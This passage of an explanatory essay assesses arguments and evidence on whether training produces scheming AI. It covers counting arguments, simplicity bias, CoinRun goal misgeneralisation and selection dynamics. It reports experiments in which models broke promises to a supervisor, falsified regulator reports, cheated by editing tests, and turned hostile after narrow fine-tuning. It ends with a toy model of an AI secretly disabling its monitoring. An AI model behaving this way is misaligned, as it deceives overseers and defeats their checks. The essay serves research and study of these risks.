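In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply with an argument of the same form that has a false conclusion. A network overfits if it does well on its training data but badly on new data. To generalise, a network has to give the right answers to new problems, whereas one that overfits can give almost any answers. There are therefore far more ways to overfit than to generalise, so by this reasoning we should expect training to produce networks that overfit.

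They work out the numbers for a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000² = 100 million problems and 19,999 possible answers. A function assigns one answer to each problem, so the number of functions is

19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 10^430,100,828.

The network in their example had 992 training problems. The number of functions that get all of those right is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) ≈ 10^430,096,561.

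If all these functions are equally likely, the chance of a correct answer to any new problem is still 1 in 19,999. Belrose and Pope report that the share of functions that get more than half of the new problems right was too small for their software to calculate. Using logarithms, it can be calculated as roughly 1 in 10^185,000,000. Yet trained networks generalise to new addition problems.

The parody also implies that larger networks should generalise worse, because they can represent more functions, most of them useless. In practice, wide networks usually generalise better than narrow ones if developers adjust the training settings to suit the width.

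Belrose and Pope show that networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. They cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who "poisoned" networks by also rewarding them for doing badly on a separate set of examples. The poisoned networks were almost perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on new data, in a task with two possible answers where guessing would be right half the time. Ordinary training produced a network that scored 98.5%, even though there were poisoned networks with similar parameters.

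### Functions and parameter settings

The parody refutes the idea that training is equally likely to produce any function that fits the data. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who had given a talk about counting arguments for scheming, replied that he had never meant to count functions. He thought we should count parameter settings, or the programs that could produce the behaviour.

His example was a set of points along a straight line. Only one function continues the line, while countless others pass through the same points and then leave the line. But a program for the line is short, so there are a huge number of ways to pad it with code that does nothing, like the spare bits in the discussion of simplicity. Counting programs instead of functions therefore favours the line and predicts that a learner will generalise.

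A made-up network shows how the same thing can happen with parameters. It takes two inputs, x and y, and outputs

abx + cdy,

where each of the parameters a, b, c and d is −1, 0 or 1. There are 81 settings but only nine functions, because different settings can do the same thing. The product of two such parameters is 0 in five cases out of nine, 1 in two and −1 in two. Now suppose the training data consist of one example, in which x is 1, y is 0 and the right answer is 1. This requires ab = 1, which leaves three functions: x, x + y and x − y. If we count functions, each has a probability of 33%. But of the 18 settings that fit the example, ten produce x and only four produce each of the others. If we count settings, the function that ignores y has a probability of 56%. If the network multiplied y by four parameters instead of two, the figure would be 80%.

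Real networks have a similar bias. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes experiments by Pérez and colleagues in 2019, in which randomly chosen parameters produced some functions far more often than others. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose. In 2025, Mingard and colleagues found a similar pattern and showed that networks generalised worse when a change to their set-up weakened the bias.

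Pakman and colleagues also tested how much of a network's success the bias can explain. They used small image classifiers in which every weight is either +1 or −1. The simplest had 75,958 weights, so there were 2^75,958 possible settings. Finding good ones by guessing would take far too long, so the researchers used an algorithm from statistical physics to estimate how many settings reach each level of accuracy. They then looked only at settings that got every training image right and asked how well a typical one would do on new images. For handwritten digits, the simplest network gave these results:

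| Training images | Accuracy if all functions that fit are equally likely | Accuracy of a typical setting that fits | Accuracy after gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 10% | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 10% | 75.0% | 88.5% |

The 10% figures arise because there are ten digits to choose from. With 600 images, counting parameter settings gives a prediction 13.5 percentage points too low, while counting functions gives one 78.5 points too low. Much of the tendency to generalise therefore comes from the network's structure rather than from gradient descent. With 30 images, gradient descent makes a much larger difference. Across three networks and two sets of images, this difference was always smaller with 600 images than with 30, although it didn't always shrink steadily as the number of images grew. These networks are tiny and unusual, so the figures may not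 apply to large language models.

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) started with a trained network and estimated how likely random initial parameters would be to land close to it and behave almost identically. For a small language model with 31 million parameters, the estimate was 1 in 10^360,000,000. They also compared a poisoned image classifier with an ordinary one. By the end of training, the poisoned network occupied a smaller region of the parameter space, so a random draw would be less likely to produce it. This fits the view that training tends to find solutions that take up more space. They think the strictest form of that view, that training amounts to a fair random draw from the parameter settings that fit the data, is probably false. They also don't know how close their estimates are to the true sizes.

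Hubinger's correction is therefore well supported as an explanation of why networks generalise, but it doesn't provide a count of schemers. Turner, who proved the power-seeking theorems discussed earlier, agreed that counting functions was a mistake. He thought a sound argument would have to estimate how much of the parameter space leads to scheming, which would be very hard. Hubinger agreed that nobody understood the space well enough to do it. Belrose objected that "more parameter settings lead to scheming" is a factual claim that could easily be false.

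Without such a count, Hubinger reasons about simpler stand-ins for a network, such as short programs or small circuits. Belrose saw no reason to think these had the same biases as a trained network. Pakman and colleagues could test their estimates because anyone can check whether a network has recognised a digit. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a randomly chosen setting of a large model's parameters would make it a schemer.

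Turner concluded that the counting arguments provide almost no evidence that training on text, followed by light training on human feedback, will produce schemers. He judged the counting arguments in his own two papers on power-seeking to be irrelevant too. But he set aside systems that developers deliberately train to act as autonomous agents, which many people worry about most.

### What ignorance would have justified

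Carlsmith defended the hazy argument differently. He thought that someone who knew nothing about how neural networks generalise would have been right to take overfitting seriously, as many researchers did. Belrose and Pope themselves cite a popular 2006 textbook that illustrates the danger with curves that pass through every data point but are useless for predicting new ones.

The failed prediction counts more heavily against a method the more confident that method was meant to make people. Someone who gave overfitting a 60% chance also gave a 40% chance to what happened, so the failure is only weak evidence against their method. Someone who treated all functions as equally likely would have put the chance of good results on the addition problems at about 1 in 10^185,000,000. The parody is therefore very strong evidence against the strict argument but much weaker evidence against the hazy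 one.

Belrose and Pope think the hazy argument fails too, since there were also "lots of ways" to overfit and networks still generalised. Carlsmith replied with another example about Bob. Learning that Bob spent last weekend at one of the town's few golf courses, rather than at one of its many cinemas, doesn't tell us much about where he eats. Similarly, knowing that training avoids overfitting might not tell us whether it avoids scheming.

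The comparison seems too generous to the hazy argument. Golf has little to do with food, but overfitting and scheming both depend on how the same training method selects among solutions that fit the data. If Bob regularly ignored the most common option, we would stop giving much weight to the number of restaurants of each kind. Still, Carlsmith is right that critics must also identify what training favours and show that schemers lack it.

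A bias towards simplicity might not make schemers less likely, because they have so many possible goals that some could be simple. Belrose and Pope suggest two other biases that might. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically when it noticed a subtle sign that it could escape. Deep networks also behave somewhat like collections of shallow ones, which may be poor at long chains of reasoning.

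Neither point is strong. Language models can learn that the single word "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence, so a subtle cue can make a large difference. A model can also work through a long chain of reasoning by writing it out one step at a time.

The extra work that scheming requires is a more promising candidate. A schemer has to work out that good behaviour serves its long-term goal, and keep checking whether the time has come to stop behaving well. Carlsmith guesses that this disadvantage substantially outweighs any benefit from having a simpler goal, but he isn't sure that either is large enough to matter. Developers might be able to increase the disadvantage, for example by giving models less time to think.

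### Whether a network has a goal slot

Counting goals makes most sense if a network stores its goal separately from its abilities. Carlsmith describes this as a "goal slot" attached to a "goal-achieving engine". If someone replaced gold coins with staples in the slot, the engine would immediately start pursuing staples. He contrasts this with a "tangled kludge" of habits, impulses and patterns of attention that together tend to produce certain results.

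Belrose and Pope call the belief in a real inner goal that explains an AI's behaviour "goal realism". They prefer "goal reductionism", on which an AI learns a large number of habits that different situations trigger, and talk of its goal is a convenient summary of what it does. (This is why they deny that Huemer's restriction allows an even spread over goals.)

One of their reasons is that, as mentioned earlier, keeping goals fully separate from abilities is inefficient. The AI researcher Beren Millidge explains that an engine that could serve any goal has to keep information it doesn't need for its present goal, and can't take shortcuts that work only for that goal. A system that only delivers parcels in one city can memorise the streets, while one that might have to pursue any goal would also need information about chemistry and tax law.

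This is a good reason not to expect full separation by default. However, developers of general-purpose assistants want a model that can take on almost any task a user sets, so some separation may be worthwhile despite its drawbacks. Even then, the flexible part might be the current task rather than the model's final goal. A model could plan equally well for thousands of users while the preferences that make it helpful, or unhelpful, remain spread across its parameters.

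Even an explicit inner objective may not describe what a system as a whole is trying to do. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital planner that asks a language model for many possible operation plans, then picks the one that a classifier trained on past cases rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, it might tell staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. It probably wouldn't blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery, because the classifier has learned to recognise signs of risk in ordinary plans, and nothing in those plans would lead it to give blackmail an especially low score. The system searches for plans with low scores but doesn't care more broadly about avoiding lawsuits.

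Belrose and Pope also discuss a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog that snaps at flies also snaps at small black dots, and where most black dots are flies, both descriptions fit the frog's behaviour equally well. Fodor thought there had to be a fact about which one the frog was aiming at, and that natural selection couldn't determine it. Belrose and Pope reply that selection only has to produce a frog that behaves well in the situations it is likely to meet.

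That reply removes the philosophical puzzle but leaves a practical one. If someone moves the frog to a laboratory and flicks black pellets past it, it might snap at them and go hungry, whatever we say about its true goal. A reductionist can still ask how an AI will behave in situations unlike its training, such as when it has far more power. Carlsmith also objects that explicit goals clearly explain some human behaviour. Someone may buy a plane ticket because they want to go to New York and know the ticket will get them there. Belrose and Pope say they didn't intend to deny that some AIs will have goals in the everyday sense.

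Whether goals are tangled may matter more for how a model could become a schemer. Carlsmith considers a model that has come to understand its training but whose goal doesn't yet earn the highest possible reward. Gradient descent will then tend to change the model, and perhaps the smallest change that increases its reward would make it a schemer. For example, if a model's goal is to get gold coins in the current episode, removing the restriction to the current episode would be enough to give it a long-term goal.

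Here the number of schemer-like goals might matter even if training doesn't choose among them at random. In Bob's town, if the 111 restaurants are scattered at random, the one nearest his house has a 90% chance of being Chinese. But if all the Chinese restaurants are next door to one another, they count as one location out of 12, and the chance falls to about 8%. Schemer-like goals might be similarly close together, because reaching any of them from a short-term goal requires the same change, adding an interest in what happens after the episode.

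Training faces two further obstacles to producing a schemer. Gradient descent works in small steps and can't jump to a distant solution, however good it is, so a model that was slightly more like a schemer would have to score slightly better, and it isn't clear that it would. If the model is a messy collection of habits that all concern the current episode, training would also have to redirect many of them at once. Improving the model's existing grasp of honesty, or of what counts as a coin, looks like a smaller change. Carlsmith finds these points fairly reassuring, but not enough to rule out scheming.

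### A video game with a misplaced coin

An early experiment shows how a network can learn the wrong goal and how developers can correct it. CoinRun is a video game in which a character has to reach a coin. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand edge. The agent learned to go right rather than to get the coin. Putting the coin in random places in only a couple of per cent of the training episodes fixed the problem.

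A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay cites this as evidence against the claim that, because there are many ways to do well in training, you don't get what you train for. The varied episodes ruled out "always go right", but they left an astronomical number of strange alternatives, such as getting the coin except in levels with some feature that never came up in training. Suppose that 2^1,000 unintended goals fit the original episodes and 2^900 of them also fit the varied ones. If every remaining goal were equally likely, the agent would almost certainly have learned an unintended one, but it learned to get the coin.

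A bias towards simple functions explains both results better. "Go right" and "get the coin" are both simple, and both fit the original episodes. Once a few episodes separated them, training favoured "get the coin" because the strange alternatives that still fit were more complicated. The likely mistakes are therefore the few simple goals that happen to match the intended one in training.

This is encouraging for developers who can work out what is on the list. The barn-painting AI that likes bright colours would do badly if its training also included painting some barns grey. But the first agent's mistake was also simple, so a bias towards simplicity doesn't guarantee the intended goal. Developers also can't use that bias to identify which features of the training they have forgotten to vary.

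### When every goal fits the training data

Byrnes responds to the CoinRun example by arguing that a schemer would behave correctly in every training episode, whatever its goal. A model that wants to maximise blackness, say, would do best by giving correct answers until its trainers can no longer stop it. Moving the coin exposes an agent that only goes right, but a schemer would still get the coin. The agent that only goes right doesn't know it is in training, so it has no reason to pretend.

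Bayes's rule makes the difference clear, although gradient descent only roughly resembles Bayesian reasoning. Let S be the hypothesis that a model is a schemer, N the hypothesis that it has the intended goal, and D a perfect record in training. Then

P(S | D) / P(N | D) = [P(S) / P(N)] × [P(D | S) / P(D | N)].

Suppose that training includes 200 episodes with a misplaced coin, that an agent that only goes right has a one in ten chance of hitting the coin by luck in each, and that an agent with the intended goal always succeeds. If we replace S with the hypothesis that the agent only goes right, the last ratio is about 10^−200. For a perfect schemer, the ratio is 1, so no amount of good behaviour counts against scheming. The comparison then depends only on the first ratio, which the dispute about counting was originally about.

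A schemer might not be perfect, however. If its extra reasoning makes it fail one episode in a thousand, while a model with the intended goal never fails, the schemer's chance of a perfect record over 10,000 episodes is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. Small disadvantages could therefore matter a great deal, provided that they affect the score.

"Whatever its goal" is also an exaggeration. A goal that concerns only the current episode gives a model no reason to wait, and a modest long-term goal may not justify a risky plan. A model also can't scheme until it understands that it is in training. Until then, training will penalise an unintended goal whenever it leads to a lower score, as it did in CoinRun. Byrnes accepted that this kind of scheming was far beyond the CoinRun agents, and wasn't sure that it was a good way to think about the best language models either. His argument concerns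 more powerful systems, which he assumes can deceive people and make long-term plans. Under that assumption, the difficulty of learning to deceive no longer counts as evidence against schemers.

Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a model that pursues goals coherently, understands its situation, is somewhat more capable than a human and was trained by standard methods. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming would arise spontaneously in future AIs at perhaps 0.1% or less. Both figures are judgements about what training favours, and neither comes from a count.

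If schemers behave alike whatever their goals, scheming may also fail to protect the goal a schemer has. In the usual story, a schemer behaves well so that training won't change its goal. But if it would behave the same way with any of countless other goals, it would also get the same score, so training would not favour its current goal over the others. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace, another AI researcher, with the objection that the goal might then drift from one schemer-like goal to another. A model that wanted paperclips could behave perfectly throughout training and end up wanting staples. If it foresaw this, it would have less reason to scheme, unless it expected its later self, or other AIs, to want something similar.

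## What selects the agents that are built

Gradient descent is only part of the process that determines which agents exist. Before it starts, people decide what kind of system to build and what to train it on. Afterwards, they test the result and release, change or discard it. To estimate what future AIs will probably want, we could study this process instead of starting from the set of all possible goals.

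### The social and economic filter

Some commenters on Armstrong's 2012 draft expected social and economic pressures to shape the goals of AIs. One of them called these pressures "extremely narrow socio-economic filters". On this view, the space of all possible minds is about as relevant to real AIs as the set of all arrangements of a person's molecules is to the children they might have.

The commenter expected the goals of AIs to cluster around two kinds. Competition between firms would favour AIs that maximise profit, while culture would favour AIs with human-centred goals, especially if researchers copied the design of the brain. Both pressures are real, but the commenter didn't estimate how strong they were. They can also conflict, since a chatbot that keeps lonely people talking may earn more than one that tells them to phone a friend.

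Another commenter suggested that engineering constraints might filter out some goals. A superintelligence spread over many computers would have to cope with delays, because signals can't travel faster than light. Its parts would need rules for working together, and with some goals they might fight each other. The commenter guessed that only a few sets of rules work well and that they resemble human morality, which solves a similar problem among people. Even if that is right, rules for cooperation inside an AI needn't protect anyone outside it, just as cooperation within an army doesn't protect its enemies.

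*Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel 2012) is an email debate about Bostrom's paper between Goertzel and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied AI safety. In it, Goertzel named the general view the "Interdependency Thesis". It holds that different levels of intelligence will in practice go with very different probability distributions over goals. This is incompatible with P(G | I) = P(G), but not with the possibility claim. Goertzel wrote of the orthogonality thesis itself, "It may be true, but who cares about possibility 'in principle'?"

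Bostrom wrote that it would probably be easier to build a superintelligence that only calculates the digits of pi than one that values human welfare. Goertzel replied that nobody needs a superintelligence to calculate pi. He thought that one given that goal and connected to the real world would probably end up pursuing something less idiotic. Muehlhauser couldn't see why an intelligent system would consider its own final goal stupid, when it had reason to protect that goal. A reader added that some people happily spend their lives on pi, and that the work can involve statistics, new algorithms and custom-built supercomputers.

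Goertzel replies that people are unlikely to build a superintelligence devoted to computing pi, which is plausible because few would pay for it. He also claims that such a system would abandon its goal, but the social and economic pressures that affect which agents get built are not evidence for that.

Muehlhauser was just as confident in the other direction. He thought a superhuman AI would "almost certainly" pursue something other than what humans want, because human wants are complex and fragile. That is also a claim about likelihood, and it depends on how the AI's makers specify or train its goals. Goertzel admitted that he couldn't fully justify his hope that his project, OpenCog, would turn out benevolent if people raised it properly. He thought the arguments on both sides were much weaker than the intuitions behind them.

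### Evolved agents and designed ones

Living things are the only large population of agents whose origins scientists understand well, and several kinds of constraint have shaped them. An agent has to hold together as a distinct object while taking in food and information. Once such objects reproduce, natural selection favours some over others, but it can only modify what already exists. Humans and the bacterium *E. coli*, for example, still share most of their genetic code. Logic and decision theory also constrain agents that can reason, whatever those agents are made of.

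On Earth, these constraints began to apply in that order. An AI's designers can ignore the order and build a system that reasons about decision theory but has never had to feed itself or reproduce. Animals' drives are therefore a poor guide to the drives of AIs.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* bases a reassuring argument on this difference:

1. Living things have to keep rebuilding themselves or they die.
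2. Natural selection has therefore given them internal substitutes for selection. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it.
3. Their values, including the drive to survive, developed from such mechanisms.
4. A language model produces text for other people, does not maintain itself, and gets its goals from users' prompts.
5. So it has no motive of its own to survive, dominate or compete for resources.

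The paper adds that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge, and need both. Any action has too many possible consequences for a machine to check them all, a difficulty known as the frame problem. Human values help a model recognise which consequences matter.

This is a good reason not to expect an AI to be hungry or territorial by default. But step 5 follows only if natural selection, or something very like it, is the only source of such motives. Training also selects among behaviours, and a system that never needs to eat could still learn to keep itself running because interrupted tasks earn no reward. Knowing what matters to people doesn't guarantee good intentions either, since successful con artists have that knowledge too. The argument is about current language models, so it might not apply to machines that people design to maintain themselves.

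### Narrow selection and the wrong target

A selection process can rule out most goals and still select the wrong ones. Given why companies build AIs, an AI is very unlikely to want to count sand, but it might still want something close to what its developers intended and different in an important way. Armstrong allowed for this when he predicted that the range of likely goals would narrow to either the intended ones or particular mistakes. Marks argues that the goals that training favours may still be dangerous.

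Such mistakes happen partly because people can select only for what they can measure. According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* gives the example of universities that judge scientists by how many papers they publish, and get more papers of lower quality. An AI developer who rewards code for passing tests may likewise get code that passes the tests without doing what the developer wanted. Even when the filter works as intended, it can produce an AI that harms people if its developers want something harmful.

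Some of the selection happens after training. Marks treats a language model as a simulator that can play many characters, only some of which pursue goals. A user might ask it, on purpose or by accident, to play an agent that maximises something. On this view, one trained model doesn't correspond to a single goal, and the goals active at any time depend partly on what users ask for.

### Twenty bits of selection

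Whether selection makes the initial distribution of goals irrelevant depends on what it can act on. Suppose that there are a million unwanted goals and one wanted goal, all equally likely at first. The odds against the wanted goal are a million to one, or about 2^20 to one. Let one bit of selection be whatever halves the odds of each unwanted goal relative to the wanted one. Then

log₂(final odds) = log₂(initial odds) + bits of selection,

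where the odds are those in favour of the wanted goal. Twenty bits make the odds about even.

If there were a billion unwanted goals, it would take only ten more bits to reach the same odds. Training can provide far more evidence than that. In the earlier CoinRun calculation, it provided about 664 bits against the goal of going right. When training penalises every unwanted goal this heavily, the initial distribution hardly matters.

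If 1,000 of the unwanted goals lead to exactly the same behaviour in training as the wanted one, selection can eliminate the other 999,000, but the odds against the wanted goal will not fall below 1,000 to one however long training lasts. Those final odds depend entirely on the initial weights. If the wanted goal had started out 4,000 times as likely as each of the others, perhaps because it was simpler for a network to represent, the final odds would be four to one in its favour.

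Similar arithmetic works for real training runs. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the attempts that earn more reward more likely in future. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an equation from population genetics to predict the results. Let L be the logarithm of the odds that a model shows some behaviour, and let g be the behaviour's advantage, meaning how many standard deviations its rewards are above those of the alternatives. The equation then amounts to

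dL/dt = kg,

where k is a constant that depends on how fast the model learns. A behaviour with a positive advantage becomes steadily more common on this scale, while one with no advantage stays as common as it was at the start.

The researchers estimated the constant from a single run and used it to predict how much each part of the reward would rise in 318 runs. The correlation between prediction and result was 0.79. They also used the constant, along with measurements taken before reinforcement learning began, to predict whether a given kind of misbehaviour would spread or die out under different rewards. The equation predicts behaviour, but it can't predict which of two goals a model will have if both produce the same behaviour, because both then have the same advantage.

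A model's starting point also matters when a behaviour is rare, because training can't reward something that never happens. If a model does something once in a million attempts, it has only about a 10% chance of doing it at all in 100,000. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes an experiment in which models could keep using a key, which usually worked, or switch to a hammer. When 1 in 23 decisions in the models' earlier training data was a switch, nine out of ten runs that compared small groups of attempts learned to switch, and reinforcement learning closed 83% of the gap between the original model's performance and the best possible. When switching was rarer, reinforcement learning kept rewarding the key and removed between a quarter and a half of the small probability that the models had originally given to the hammer.

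Reinforcement learning can't reward a strategy that a model never tries, whether the strategy is useful or harmful. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics and recommends paying more attention to what a model is like before heavy reinforcement learning begins.

Traits can also spread without earning any reward themselves, so developers who know exactly what they are rewarding may still not know which traits they are selecting. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 50 of which flatter the user. If 30 of the flattering answers are correct but only 20 of the others are, and training keeps only correct answers, the share of flattering answers rises from 50% to 60%. It then stops rising, because every remaining answer earns the same reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this effect in a simple simulation,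 where a trait that played no part in the reward became more common if it tended to accompany good actions and less common if it tended to accompany bad ones.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

A model that wants the reward itself could do well under almost any system of rewards, and Carlsmith included one in his list of models that would score highly. Researchers use "reward-seeking" slightly more broadly, for a model whose behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores its work. A reward-seeker might value high scores for their own sake, or want them only as a means to something else.

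*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Its framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many different environments, such as reward-seeking.

Suppose, for example, that a training run can supply 40 bits of reinforcement, divided equally among its environments. Each environment reinforces reward-seeking and a special trick that no other environment reinforces. Suppose also that reward-seeking starts out 30 bits less likely than each trick.

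| Environments | Reinforcement for each trick | Reinforcement for reward-seeking | Reward-seeking compared with each trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 bits | 40 bits | 30 bits behind |
| 2 | 20 bits | 40 bits | 10 bits behind |
| 10 | 4 bits | 40 bits | 6 bits ahead |

Reward-seeking begins a billion times less likely than the trick, but with ten environments it ends up 64 times as likely. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed toy model. Enough variety in training could make reward-seeking dominant, however unlikely it was at the start.

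Varying the training levels helped to correct the CoinRun agent, but it is less useful against a strategy such as reward-seeking, which works wherever the coin is. Doing what the developers want also works in many environments, so variety alone doesn't favour reward-seeking over that. Grader mistakes do, because a reward-seeker then gets more reward than a model that does what its developers intended. If each mistake doubled the odds of reward-seeking, 20 mistakes would turn odds of a million to one against it into about even odds.

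### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for reward-seeking in a training run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. A model that pursues reward and a model that pursues its developers' goals behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore gave the model false beliefs under which the two kinds of model would behave differently.

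They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and that OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other copy's documents implied the reverse. None of the documents described how an AI would respond, so the models had no example to imitate. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and could complete a coding task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

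| Stage of o3's training | Model believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Model believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Early in training, the model's odds of breaking a promise roughly doubled when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task. Late in training, the same belief multiplied the odds by about 68. The late model could look very honest or very dishonest, depending on what it thought would earn a high score. A second test, in which a model could falsify reports to a regulator, gave a similar result.

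Later models might simply have absorbed the documents better. To check this, the researchers also set different parties against one another over harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Over four stages of training, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and European law. When the documents left the grader out, for example by setting users against European law, the results changed much less, although better absorption would presumably have affected those comparisons too.

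Højmark and colleagues also tested models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks and that had learned to cheat by editing the tests. The models chose between two coding styles, and the researchers varied which one the grader supposedly preferred. This shifted the choices of an ordinary open model, gpt-oss-120b, by an average of 33 percentage points, and those of the version that had learned to cheat by 86 points. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was 2 points in the ordinary version and 15 in the version that had learned to cheat.

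These results are evidence against an even spread of goals, because o3 became more sensitive to what the grader rewarded, as people who had thought about the training process expected. The results also fit poorly with the view that a language model takes its goals only from users' prompts. In one transcript, which the researchers chose because it was striking, a user asked for an odd number, but the model gave an even one because accompanying data described a grader that rewarded even numbers.

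The results are weaker evidence about whether a model's goals are independent of its capability. The late model had more reinforcement learning than the early one, which probably made it both more capable and more interested in its grader, so the greater capability may not have caused the greater interest. The experiment also can't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else, and only the second kind could be a schemer.

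The main evidence is also limited because it comes from one training run, mostly on short coding tasks, and the models had no safety training. More capable models might notice that someone had implanted their beliefs. Højmark and colleagues still expect reward-seeking to grow, because developers are using more reinforcement learning and models are getting better at recognising their situation.

### Narrow training with broad effects

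Training can also change much more than developers intend. In 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. The new version then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, sometimes writing that AIs should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile, compared with none of the original model's. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Training on the same sort of code did not have this effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

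Reinforcement learning can do something similar. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), cited by Højmark and colleagues, found that rewarding a model for cheating on its tasks made it behave worse in unrelated situations. One remedy is to tell the model during training that the cheating is allowed, which reduces the conflict between what its developers seem to want and what they reward. This helps only partly. Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that common remedies can leave the bad behaviour in place but hidden until something in the context triggers it.

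Training a model to write insecure code can also make it hostile to people, which would be surprising if an AI's goals were independent of one another and evenly spread. A likely explanation is that insecure code, hostility and deceit go together in the human writing that models learn from, so training that favours one makes the others more likely. A model's goals can therefore form familiar, humanlike clusters, and a small mistake in training can make the model very different from what its developers wanted.

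The effect doesn't bear on whether a hostile language model could exist, which nobody doubted. It is also hard to extrapolate to later systems. Betley and colleagues altered a finished model with a small set of examples, and much longer training on tasks that have little to do with human writing might weaken the associations a system learned from text.

### Whether larger models want the same things

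If intelligence itself shifted the distribution of goals, more capable models might have more similar goals. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported something like this in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They asked many language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, then used the answers to estimate how much each model valued each outcome. The more capable models had preferences that were more consistent and more similar to one another's.

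This is evidence against independence, at least among the models that companies have built. But those models learned from much of the same text, and larger ones learned it more thoroughly. Two students who read the same textbook carefully will agree more than two who skim it, even if the textbook is wrong. To separate the effects of intelligence and shared data, researchers would have to train equally capable models on very different data and see whether their preferences still converged. A model's answers to a survey may also differ from what it would pursue as an agent.

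Convergence also wouldn't make the shared preferences good. Some models in the study valued human lives differently depending on the country people lived in, which their developers presumably didn't intend.

### Why the filter may change

The way agents are selected may change. If AIs take over part of the work of choosing training data and designing rewards, their goals will influence which agents get built next, and those agents could inherit any mistakes in the goals.

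Greater ability can also change which behaviours training favours. Suppose that a model gains one point if it secretly disables its monitoring and loses a tenth of a point if someone catches it. If it succeeds with probability q, its average gain is

q − 0.1(1 − q),

which is positive only when q is above 1/11, or about 9%. While models succeed once in a thousand attempts, training discourages them from trying. For a model that succeeded half the time, the same rewards would encourage it. Researchers who tested only the weaker models would see this behaviour becoming rarer as training went on, and might wrongly expect the trend to continue.
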